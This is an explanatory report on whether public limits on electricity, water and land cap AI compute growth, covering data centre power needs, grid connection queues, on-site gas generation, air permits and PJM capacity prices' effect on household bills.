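# Do Limits on Electricity, Water and Land Cap the Growth of AI Compute?

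## How do public decisions affect the amount of AI compute?

AI compute is the total computing capacity of the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nearly all of it sits in data centres, large buildings that house computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. To get more of it, a company needs chips and money, but also electricity, water, land and permits, which the public has a say over. For example, a county board can refuse to rezone farmland, and a city-owned utility can decline to supply water. *Public resource limits* are limits that voters, governments or public utilities place on electricity, water or land for data centres. They plainly stop individual projects, but it is much less obvious whether they reduce the world's total AI compute, because a company that loses one site may build later, build somewhere else, or pay more to build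 in the same place.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits, counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and run specialised AI chips. As a rule of thumb, neighbouring means less than 10 km apart. The chips sit close together in racks so they can exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack a little over two metres tall holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. The water then releases the heat outdoors, either by evaporating in a cooling tower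 or through refrigeration units that blow air over coils and keep most of the water in the loop.

Builders and utilities state the size of such a site in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the average electricity use of Seattle. Floor area is a poor guide to computing capacity, and a chip count goes out of date whenever the owner replaces the chips. A developer has to secure the power supply early and cannot easily enlarge it afterwards.

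Some gigawatt figures for data centres cover only the computers, while others cover the whole site. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's database, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 MW of "IT power", meaning power for the computers and their networking. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. The 99 sites in the database have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total capacity. Because of idle time and maintenance, a typical site draws 60 to 80% of its capacity on average.

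### From gigawatts to compute

GPUs use only about 40% of the power that an AI data centre takes in. Epoch AI derives this figure from the specifications of a recent Nvidia system. For each watt that the GPUs draw, the whole server draws 1.53 watts, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and connections. Network switches and management computers outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4 at peak load. The data centre therefore draws 2.44 watts (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4) for each watt that the GPUs draw, which makes the GPUs' share 41%.

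The second factor in the conversion is how much computing a chip does per watt it receives. Because chips vary widely in performance, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real workloads can fall short of this peak performance.

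A rough calculation shows what a gigawatt buys. An H100 has a maximum draw of 700 watts, or about 1.7 kilowatts with the overheads, so a 1 GW site could run some 585,000 of them. The later B200 draws 1,200 watts, and in Epoch AI's chip data it counts as about 2.5 H100s. The same site could run only about 340,000 B200s, but they would amount to some 860,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half as much compute again from the same electricity. Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, comes out at about 850,000 per gigawatt once its IT power is scaled up by 1.4. (Both numbers probably lean on the same chip specifications, so the agreement is only a sanity check.)

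Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had historically doubled every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have disclosed its computing capacity in units of power over several years. That capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold over the same two years, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power rose by a factor of nine or ten, and better chips account for the rest of the increase in compute.

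### How fast compute and power are growing

Epoch AI estimates that global AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, doubling roughly every seven months. That period includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and growth has slowed since. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of compute capacity over a year at 2.6-fold. The figures around 2.5 are the better guide to current growth.

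Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW). It multiplied the maximum draw of each type of chip by the number sold, and then by 2.5 for overheads. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a figure of just over 10 GW, which is consistent with this estimate because it covers the chips alone. The 30 GW is an upper estimate of what AI was drawing at the time, because it assumes every chip was running at full load, and some were not running yet.

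If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and each watt yields 1.4 times as much compute each year, power must grow by 3.3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.4-fold. Yet *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI, reports that data centre power requirements have been roughly doubling each year. Part of the gap arises because the overview ties the doubling to the power needed to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), whereas the 3.3 comes from sales of all AI chips, whatever their use. The choice of years also matters, since the newer growth rate of 2.5 gives 2.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.8-fold. The confidence interval around 3.3 gives power growth of between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold, and "roughly doubling" is compatible with most of that range.

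The largest single sites offer another check on the 1.4 figure. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months. Those rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, and their ratio is also 1.4.

Growing 1.8-fold to 2.4-fold from 30 GW requires between 24 and 41 GW of new capacity in a single year. This is a naive extrapolation, but it shows roughly how much new capacity utilities, councils and regulators around the world have to agree to for compute to stay on trend.

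### From a proposed site to running chips

Much of what companies announce never gets that far. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an announced project needs several scarce things at once, including political permission, and should not be counted as electricity consumption. The table lists the usual steps in the United States. Developers work on several of them in parallel, and the details vary by state.

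| Step | What the project needs | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | A large tract, and often a rezoning or special-use permit | Landowners; planning commissions, city councils and county boards |
| Water | A supply contract or a right to pump, and permission to discharge | Water utilities, many of them city-owned; state water agencies |
| Grid connection | A study of the new load, a contract, and often new lines and substations | The electric utility; the grid operator; state utility commissions, which rule on rates and on much new infrastructure |
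| On-site generation, instead of the grid or alongside it | Turbines and a gas supply, or another source | Local zoning bodies; in some states, a board that approves power plants |
| Air permit | Permission to run turbines and backup diesel generators | State or local air agencies, under the federal Clean Air Act |
| Construction | Building permits, equipment, workers and finance | Local building departments; lenders; courts, if opponents sue |
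| Chips | Deliveries from Nvidia, Google and other designers | Suppliers; for many sites abroad, the US government through export licences |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, requires 875 acres, $32 billion for construction and equipment, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of building. The plan was to run the site on its own gas turbines at first and connect to the grid later. Gas turbines need an air permit, and so do diesel generators used for more than backup. Facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face the Clean Air Act's major permitting requirements, and gigawatt-scale diesel generators could emit that much in a few hours.

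The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But new transmission lines and power plants typically take up to ten years, according to a report by Energy Central, a power industry outlet, on a 2026 study by the Electric Power Research Institute. A developer can therefore have land, zoning and a building and still be waiting for electricity. This wait is the main reason developers generate power on site.

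A project needs approval at every step, so one rejection is enough to stop it. But most of the bodies that grant these approvals decide only about one place. A county board that rejects a rezoning blocks the project on that land, but it cannot control whether the same chips run in the next county or in Malaysia.

### Delay, relocation, higher cost, or less compute

Whether blocking data centres reduces AI compute depends on which limit is *binding*. A limit is binding if relaxing it would raise the total amount of compute. Suppose that in some year chipmakers can deliver 10 million H100-equivalents, while data centres with power and permits have room for 12 million. Chips are then the binding limit, and voters could block room for 2 million without changing the total. If they blocked room for 5 million, sites would become the binding limit and the total would fall by 3 million, to 7 million.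 The effect of blocking sites therefore depends on how much spare room there is.

Real markets are more complicated than this example, because a shortage of sites raises what companies will pay for the remaining ones, so some that looked too expensive become worth building. The example is still a fair guide to what can happen after a refusal. The project may open late, move, or go ahead at a higher cost, or the world may end up with less compute than it would otherwise have had. Only the last of these outcomes is a cap on compute. One refusal can have several of these effects, as when a company moves to a second site, pays more for it and opens a year late.

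Relocation is easier for AI than for many industries because distance from the customer hardly matters. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas takes about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. But the need for power narrows the choice of countries. An extra 30 GW would be about 5% of generation in the United States, 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. A move can also lower compute in one state or country without changing the world total, so anyone who claims that compute is capped has to specify whether they mean in one place or worldwide.

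Public decisions that raise costs have only a weak effect on the amount of AI compute. Ostrovsky notes that energy is cheap compared with hardware, and argues that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power. If a county's conditions added $1 billion to the cost of a $32 billion site such as Abilene, the total would rise by about 3%. A company with a fixed budget would buy slightly less compute, but when chips are scarce a rival would probably buy the ones it gave up. Budgets are also large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that worldwide capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) was on course to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

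On any given date, a long delay looks the same as a cap. If compute is growing 2.6-fold a year and every project in the world slips by a year, the total on a given day is under 40% of what it would have been, even if every project eventually opens. Delaying one site matters far less. Abilene, at about a million H100-equivalents in late 2026, was perhaps 2% of the world total, so a year's delay would have reduced the total by about that much for a year. Newer chips would have made up some of the loss, since a site that opens a year late can use the same power supply to run chips that are 40% more efficient.

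Delays of this kind are also hard to see in the growth figures, which count chips sold, not chips in operation. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 12 million of these were running if installation takes two quarters, or 16 million if it takes one. At CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, installation took about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year, so at least there, chips were not piling up for lack of power. If public refusals began to limit the amount of compute in operation, the gap between chips sold and chips running would probably widen first. Sales would fall only later, once buyers with nowhere to put their chips ordered fewer.

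## Does the electricity grid limit AI data centres, and can companies get around it?

Most AI data centres take their electricity from the public grid, so a slow grid connection is one of the likelier reasons for purchased chips to sit unused. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that every major AI cluster except Elon Musk's still ran on grid power in December 2025. Since then, the wait for connections has pushed nearly every large AI company to order its own power plants.

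### How a data centre joins the grid

A data centre developer first files a request with the local utility or the grid operator, the organisation that balances supply and demand across a region. Engineers add the new load to a model of the grid at its busiest hour and look for lines, transformers or substations that would overload. The developer then receives a cost estimate for the necessary upgrades and either withdraws or pays for a second study, in which engineers design the physical connection and estimate the cost again. If the developer accepts the new estimate, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building. New power plants go through much the same steps in a separate queue.

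Joining these queues costs little, and grid operators process requests in the order they arrive. Regulators chose this rule in the early 2000s, when the grid had spare capacity and they worried that utilities would favour their own plants. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the rule now causes most of the delay. Developers file requests before they have customers, or file the same project in several places to see which is approved first. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests from large users, and 68% of them were for projects that had not secured any land.

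Developers withdrew 72% of the requests they had filed since 2000. A withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies of later projects, because those studies assumed the withdrawn project's upgrades would be built. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already running. Grid operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that developers have land, and a 2023 federal order pushed operators to study projects in groups, but the backlog has kept growing.

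The median wait to connect a power plant to the grid rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. S&P Global's *AI won't solve its own energy problem* (2026) puts the wait for large users in the busiest markets at more than six years. Dominion Energy, the utility at the centre of Virginia's data centre cluster, had 70 GW of requests pending in April 2026. In Texas, data centres seeking a connection in October 2025 totalled 143.5 GW, while the record peak demand on the state's main grid is 85.9 GW. Most of these projects will never be built, but their requests still slow down the real ones.

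Data centres can also face delays after signing an agreement with a utility. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that promise a site 500 MW in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers are not available sooner. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay.

### Enough power nationally, too little locally

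Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot deliver it to them. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of the system sits idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused for half the year. But when a power line is full, the operator has to run an expensive plant near the customers while a cheaper one at the other end of the line sits idle. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion across the United States in 2023.

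A state with surplus generation may still lack room to connect a campus safely at the substation a developer wants to use, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026). Whether there is room depends on nearby lines, the availability of transformers and how well the local network holds its voltage. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, a business professor in Dublin, similarly attributes the shortage more to large sites going up faster than local grids can adapt than to an absolute lack of electricity.

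Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect generation itself to run short. They count only *firm* capacity, the amount an operator can rely on when the grid is under most strain. A gigawatt of new solar panels adds much less than a gigawatt of firm capacity, because the panels produce at the same hours as existing ones and nothing after dark. By this measure the United States adds barely 15 GW a year for all users, and they forecast that spare firm capacity will fall below zero in 2027. PJM, the country's largest grid, has already fallen about 6.5 GW short of its 20% reserve target, securing only 14.4% in its capacity auction for 2027–28.

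The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different hours of the year. Electricity is plentiful most of the time, but there may not be enough in the few dozen hours when supply is tightest. Missing a reserve target does not stop a data centre from connecting, though it raises the risk of blackouts and so makes utilities more reluctant to promise more power.

New supply follows demand, but slowly. Manufacturers now take three to four years to deliver a large gas turbine or the transformer that connects it, up from a historical norm of about 18 months. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) compared counties from 2010 to 2024 and found a jump in new generating capacity about three years after data centres first arrived. The estimate for that year is too imprecise to rule out no effect, so it is weak evidence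 for the three-year figure.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, considers the grid one of several bottlenecks. In 2026 it reported that slow grid connections were pushing American developers to generate their own power from gas. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* estimates that transmission lines can take three to five times longer to complete than a renewable power plant.

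The IEA expects AI data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. That is growth of about 25% a year, down from 50% in 2025 and far below the 1.8-fold to 2.4-fold annual growth in power that the current compute trend implies. The agency therefore expects the build-out to slow considerably, though it names memory chips and finance as constraints alongside the grid.

### Making power on site

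On-site generation is often called *behind-the-meter* power because the generators are on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Nearly all of it runs on natural gas. The table gives costs and lead times from Pandey and colleagues as of December 2025, and both have been rising.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Capital cost per kilowatt | Time to obtain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
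| Small gas turbines, some of them adapted jet engines | 5–60 MW | $1,500–2,000 | 12–36 months | Full order books |
| Piston engines, like very large car engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Hundreds of units to maintain at a large site |
| Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it | About 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install | High cost, and no record at gigawatt scale |

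The most fuel-efficient option is a combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat of a large turbine to drive a second, steam-powered one. It also takes the longest to build, around two years after the turbine arrives.

Companies use on-site power in three ways. It can be a *bridge* that runs the site until the grid connection is ready. xAI did this at Colossus 1 in Memphis, which could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Once the grid connection arrives, the same turbines can serve as *backup*. Other sites use their own generation as *main power* for many years or permanently. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW of computing equipment and will run on more than five hundred gas engines, and Meta has designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to the regional grid, PJM.

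A data centre that leaves the grid has to supply its own spare capacity. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 200 MW data centre using 11 MW engines would need 26 of them, or 286 MW in total, so that 23 can run at about 80% of their capacity while three stand in reserve. The IEA estimates that such sites need 30 to 70% more capacity than their demand. This extra capacity is a large part of why on-site power usually costs more than grid power, and most operators still prefer a grid connection if they can get one in time.

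### Why orders are not capacity

The most detailed count of on-site power comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Pandey and Eliahou Ontiveros work. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report that by September 2026 manufacturers held 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centres, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. But Holbrook et al. expect only about 3 GW of US computing capacity to be running on such power by the end of 2026.

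SemiAnalysis sells this data to investors and predicted the trend early, so it has reasons to present the market as large. The two figures also measure different things. The 3 GW covers computing equipment, while the 75 GW presumably covers the rated output of generators, including spares, but this explains only a little of the gap. The IEA also found from satellite images that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects it tracks.

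One obstacle is the air permit. Regulators look at a plant's *potential to emit*, the tons of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full power all year. For gas generators, the main pollutants are nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. A plant that could emit more than 100 tons of a pollutant a year needs a federal operating permit, which adds monitoring and gives the public a chance to object. The operator can apply up to a year after starting the plant, so this permit need not delay its opening. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons must also pass a full review before construction, with air-quality modelling, the best available pollution controls and public comment, which can add years.

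The 250-ton threshold applies to ordinary turbines. For combined-cycle plants the full review starts at 100 tons, and in places with poor air quality the threshold is even lower, down to 25 tons of nitrogen oxides in Dallas and Houston. At 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, which already assumes good controls, a plant running at about 260 MW all year emits 250 tons. A gigawatt plant would emit nearly four times as much. Developers who want to avoid the full review accept legal caps on running hours, switch to fuel cells, or look for a more lenient regulator, as xAI did when it put the power plant for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi.

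Companies that build their own power plants can run into trouble with permits, as Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico did. In November 2025 the developer applied for permits for two gas plants, proposing to cap each plant's emissions just below the 250-ton threshold. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year without its proposed cap of 248.9. State officials decided they could not enforce a limit so close to the threshold, and the developer lowered both caps to 245. The public then sent in some 7,155 comments, and the state moved towards holding a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The New Mexico Supreme Court suspended the permit proceedings anyway in August, and refused to lift the suspension in September.

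Jupiter also lacks gas. Its pipeline was due in service in August 2026, but the builder did not have an approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. A company that leaves the grid avoids the queue for a grid connection, but it still needs permission from air regulators, pipeline regulators and courts.

Approval is much easier to get in Texas. A developer can build a gas pipeline there with permission mainly from one state commission, although a single landowner who refuses to sell can force a detour. The state authorised one 560 MW fuel-cell plant within four weeks for a $900 fee. Holbrook and colleagues do not take such a permit as a sign that anyone will build the plant, because a developer can get the permit without having a customer, finance or equipment.

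Equipment and workers are scarce too. The big turbine makers have no free delivery slots until after 2030, and one buyer paid 46% over the original price, counting all costs, for a resold earlier slot. Engines are easier to get because utilities rarely compete for them and their makers are expanding faster. Generators also need transformers and switchgear, which the data centres themselves need in large numbers. SemiAnalysis estimates that data centre construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027, and the country has only 10,200 boilermakers, the trade that assembles the steam parts of combined-cycle plants.

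Financing delays smaller developers in particular. A power plant for 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion. Lenders want to see a signed customer before they lend, customers want a credible opening date before they sign, and the developer cannot give a credible date without paying deposits on equipment. Once a plant is running, sudden changes in AI's power demand can damage it. At Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such jumps wear out turbine shafts, and xAI had to add 150 MW of batteries to smooth them.

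### What power costs next to chips

Companies put up with all this because electricity is cheap compared with the equipment it powers. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $526 million. The actual bill for a 1 GW site would be lower, since sites rarely draw their full capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site will cost $32 billion, while Works in Progress expects well over $40 billion. The site will draw about 1.2 GW, so it will cost roughly $27 billion to $33 billion per gigawatt, and a year's electricity will cost about 2% of the price of the site. If the owner spreads the site's cost evenly over five years, electricity makes up 7 to 9% of the combined annual cost of capital and power. Doubling the electricity price would raise that total by 7 to 9%, which would be very unlikely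 to stop the project.

The electricity bill is also small compared with revenue. Pandey and colleagues estimated that a company renting out AI chips earns $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, about 20 times the electricity bill. Holbrook and colleagues put revenue at up to $100 billion for a gigawatt that serves paying users of the best models. That figure cannot be typical, because it would imply revenue of $3 trillion a year from the roughly 30 GW of AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and much of that capacity goes to training and research, which bring in nothing directly.

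Even the lower figure justifies a private power plant. Opening six months early brings in $5 billion to $6 billion per gigawatt, which covers the $5 billion plant. This is revenue, not profit, but most of the money for chips and buildings is already spent by then. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, therefore uses "speed-to-power", how soon a site can get electricity, to explain what developers do. The price of gas is a new risk of going off-grid. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is putting $3.4 billion into on-site turbines, and conflict in the Middle East has made their fuel more expensive.

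### Is power really the bottleneck?

Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky's later overview for the same organisation gives the main reasons. American power generation has not grown for decades, but neither has demand, and prices have stayed roughly flat after inflation, so the stagnation is poor evidence that supply cannot grow. Companies willing to pay can also get some new power quickly. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to open a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. Solar power with batteries can supply more, although today's batteries run down after a few hours.

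A company that cannot get enough power in one place can also spread the work across several sites. In another report, from October 2025, Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

The best reply to this case is that being willing to pay doesn't help much when what a company needs isn't for sale. A connection queue that runs in order of arrival takes no bids, which is why Works in Progress wants grid operators to auction places in it. Turbine slots do have a price, but because the supply of turbines grows slowly, paying it mostly moves one buyer ahead of another. GE Vernova, one of the three dominant makers, plans to raise output to 24 GW a year, which would only return it to its 2007 to 2016 level. The IEA doubts that on-site generation is a faster route once many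 developers try it together. According to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie concluded that technical, regulatory and economic hurdles are keeping on-site generation and flexible connections from fixing the problem. A 140 MW site is also a small precedent when the compute trend implies 24 to 41 GW of new capacity worldwide in a single year.

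Even the analysts most pessimistic about the grid expect AI compute to keep growing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that additions of US data centre capacity will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030, with on-site power supplying well over half of the new capacity from 2028. The main disagreement is over how much on-site power companies will build. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030. If the IEA is right, on-site plants will cover roughly one year's growth at the current pace, and all other new capacity will have to connect to the grid.

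The IEA's range looks too low given the order book. Suppose each gigawatt of demand takes 1.5 GW of generators, the middle of the IEA's estimate. The 75 GW on order could then supply 50 GW of data centres. If half of those projects failed, 25 GW would be left, near the top of the range, with more than three years of further orders still to come. For the IEA's range to hold, the failure rate would have to be very high or orders would have to fall sharply. Project Jupiter is a reason to take a high failure rate seriously, but on balance the grid looks more likely to delay AI compute and raise its cost than to stop its growth. That conclusion depends heavily on gas plants, most of which have not been built yet.

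### Using less power at the worst moments

If the grid is short of capacity for only a few hours a year, a data centre could connect early by agreeing to cut its use during those hours. In theory, this is a cheaper way around the grid's limits. According to Works in Progress, grids covering most of the United States could take on 76 GW of new load if the new users agreed to disconnect for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky also gives 76 GW, for a 0.25% cut in annual consumption, which is equivalent because 0.25% of a year is about 22 hours. A site that reduced its power only partly would spread the same cut over more hours.

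The cost of these interruptions looks very small. A chip rental business that earns $11 billion per gigawatt a year would lose about $28 million by shutting down for 22 hours. Instead of shutting down, it could run on batteries, because each interruption would last a few hours at most. Four-hour batteries for a full gigawatt cost about $1.3 billion ($1,300 per kilowatt), a quarter of the cost of an off-grid gas plant. Some AI developers already tolerate more downtime than this. Meta aims for 99% availability at many of its newer AI data centres, which allows for 88 hours of outage a year.

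Few sites do this, partly because of the rules. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that grid studies treat a data centre, its generators and its batteries as if they all drew power from the grid at once. A developer who adds batteries to help the grid can therefore face a larger upgrade bill and a longer wait. Backup generators are not an easy substitute, because most burn diesel and would soon reach the air-permit thresholds.

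Sources also disagree about how flexible AI work is. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* claims that operators can pause both training and inference (running a finished model for users) far more easily than ordinary data centre work. Mughees and colleagues argue that operators generally cannot delay inference, because users are waiting for the answers. Their objection seems right for chatbots but is weaker for work that can finish overnight. In any case, operators may only need to cut part of their power use. S&P Global reports that an Nvidia system reduced a data centre's power by 25% during grid stress without interrupting critical work.

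Grid operators have seen data centres disconnect unexpectedly. In July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centres to disconnect more than 3 GW of load within a short time, and the sudden loss of demand raised the voltage across the region. Operators will therefore want proof that a data centre can reduce its load gradually and on command before they rely on it to do so.

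Texas has made some of this compulsory. Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, covers users of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must install equipment that lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, cut their power in an emergency that would otherwise force it to black out other customers. ERCOT can also order large users to switch to backup generators or reduce their load, and the law requires the state's utility commission to set up a paid scheme for those that volunteer. Meeting these requirements does not in itself get a data centre connected sooner.

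Regulators have attached stricter terms where a data centre takes over the output of an existing power plant. In Freestone County, a 760 MW data centre may draw on a 1,099 MW gas plant that used to serve the grid. If ERCOT tells it to, the data centre must cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes, so that the plant's full output can return to the grid.

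## Do data centres raise household electricity bills, and who pays?

Data centres' power use provokes political resistance mainly because of electricity bills, which can affect households far from any data centre. Whether data centres raise those bills depends mostly on how much spare capacity the grid has when they arrive and how regulators divide the cost.

### How one large customer changes everyone's rates

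Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to pay for its plants and lines however much electricity people use. Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year and has fixed costs of $1 billion, or $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then buys another million megawatt-hours a year. If the existing plants and lines can serve it, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls to $91, and everyone's rates can fall. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new plants and lines, the fixed cost rises to $109 per megawatt-hour, and rates rise unless the data centre pays the difference.

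A large user can also raise prices by making power scarce. This effect is strongest in a *capacity market*, an auction in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in a future year. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest and for Washington, D.C., pays every plant it accepts the same price, so a little extra demand can raise the payment to all of them. In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 MW at $325 per megawatt per day, or $16.4 billion a year. Each additional $10 on the daily price would add about $500 million a year.

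### Evidence that growth lowered prices

In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), most of them at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to explain how each of the 48 contiguous states' average inflation-adjusted electricity price changed between 2019 and 2024. Their regression included growth in electricity sales, rooftop solar, renewable energy mandates, exposure to gas prices and other factors. A 10% increase in sales was associated with a price 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, with a standard error of 0.1 cents. They attribute this to utilities' heavy spending on replacing old lines, which states with growing demand could spread over more sales.

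The effect was much weaker, and no longer statistically significant, for residential prices alone. Commercial customers led the growth in demand, and regulators have tended to divide costs in ways that favour large customers.

The average can also fall without anyone's rate falling. Suppose a state's customers pay 13 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, and new data centres add 10% to sales at 8 cents. The average drops by about 0.45 cents, three quarters of the effect in the study, only because more of the electricity is sold at the lower rate. The study is good evidence against the claim that growing demand generally raised prices before 2025, but it provides little evidence on whether data centres lowered household bills.

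Ostrovsky adds that electricity prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an unusually large share of the power, often rose less than in the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025. But the Berkeley data end in 2024, when much of the grid still had spare capacity. Wiser and colleagues themselves cite PJM as proof that a spike in demand can raise bills quickly.

### What happened in PJM

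PJM's capacity price rose ninefold in a single auction. The table combines prices from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) with estimates by Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. Hammer lists those estimates for each auction in *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*.

| Delivery year (from June) | Price per MW per day | Total | Part due to data centres | Share |
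|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Measuring from 2024/25 makes the increase look especially large, because that year's price was the lowest in at least seven years. Before adjusting for inflation, the price has roughly doubled since 2018/19, when it was $164.77.

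The monitor's figures compare what each auction cost with what it would have cost without data centre load. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the difference over the four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46.2% of all capacity charges. Even without data centres, the 2025/26 auction would have cost about $5.4 billion, more than twice the previous year's total. As other causes, Hammer mentions the retirement of more than 9 GW of power plants from 2023 to 2025 and new rules that give wind and solar less credit.

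A price cap has limited the last three auctions, so the monitor's estimate leaves out whatever data centres would have added above the cap. The falling share in the table therefore does not mean that data centres matter less than before. PJM calculates that without the cap, the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. The cap was a response to anger over bills. E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* reports that Pennsylvania's governor had threatened to pull the state out of PJM, and that other governors and the White House also pressed for lower prices.

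PJM warns that a price cap can discourage investment in new plants, so holding prices down for households could leave less power for data centres. The latest auction shows little sign of this. In PJM's simulation, removing the cap added only 77 MW to the capacity bought, although PJM cannot know what other plants owners might have offered at a higher price.

### From the auction to the household bill

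Monitoring Analytics reports that wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, including capacity and all other charges, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Energy, the electricity itself, accounted for about 60% of the rise, and its price was highest in January. Monitoring Analytics attributes $11.11, or 9.7%, of the $114.50 to data centres.

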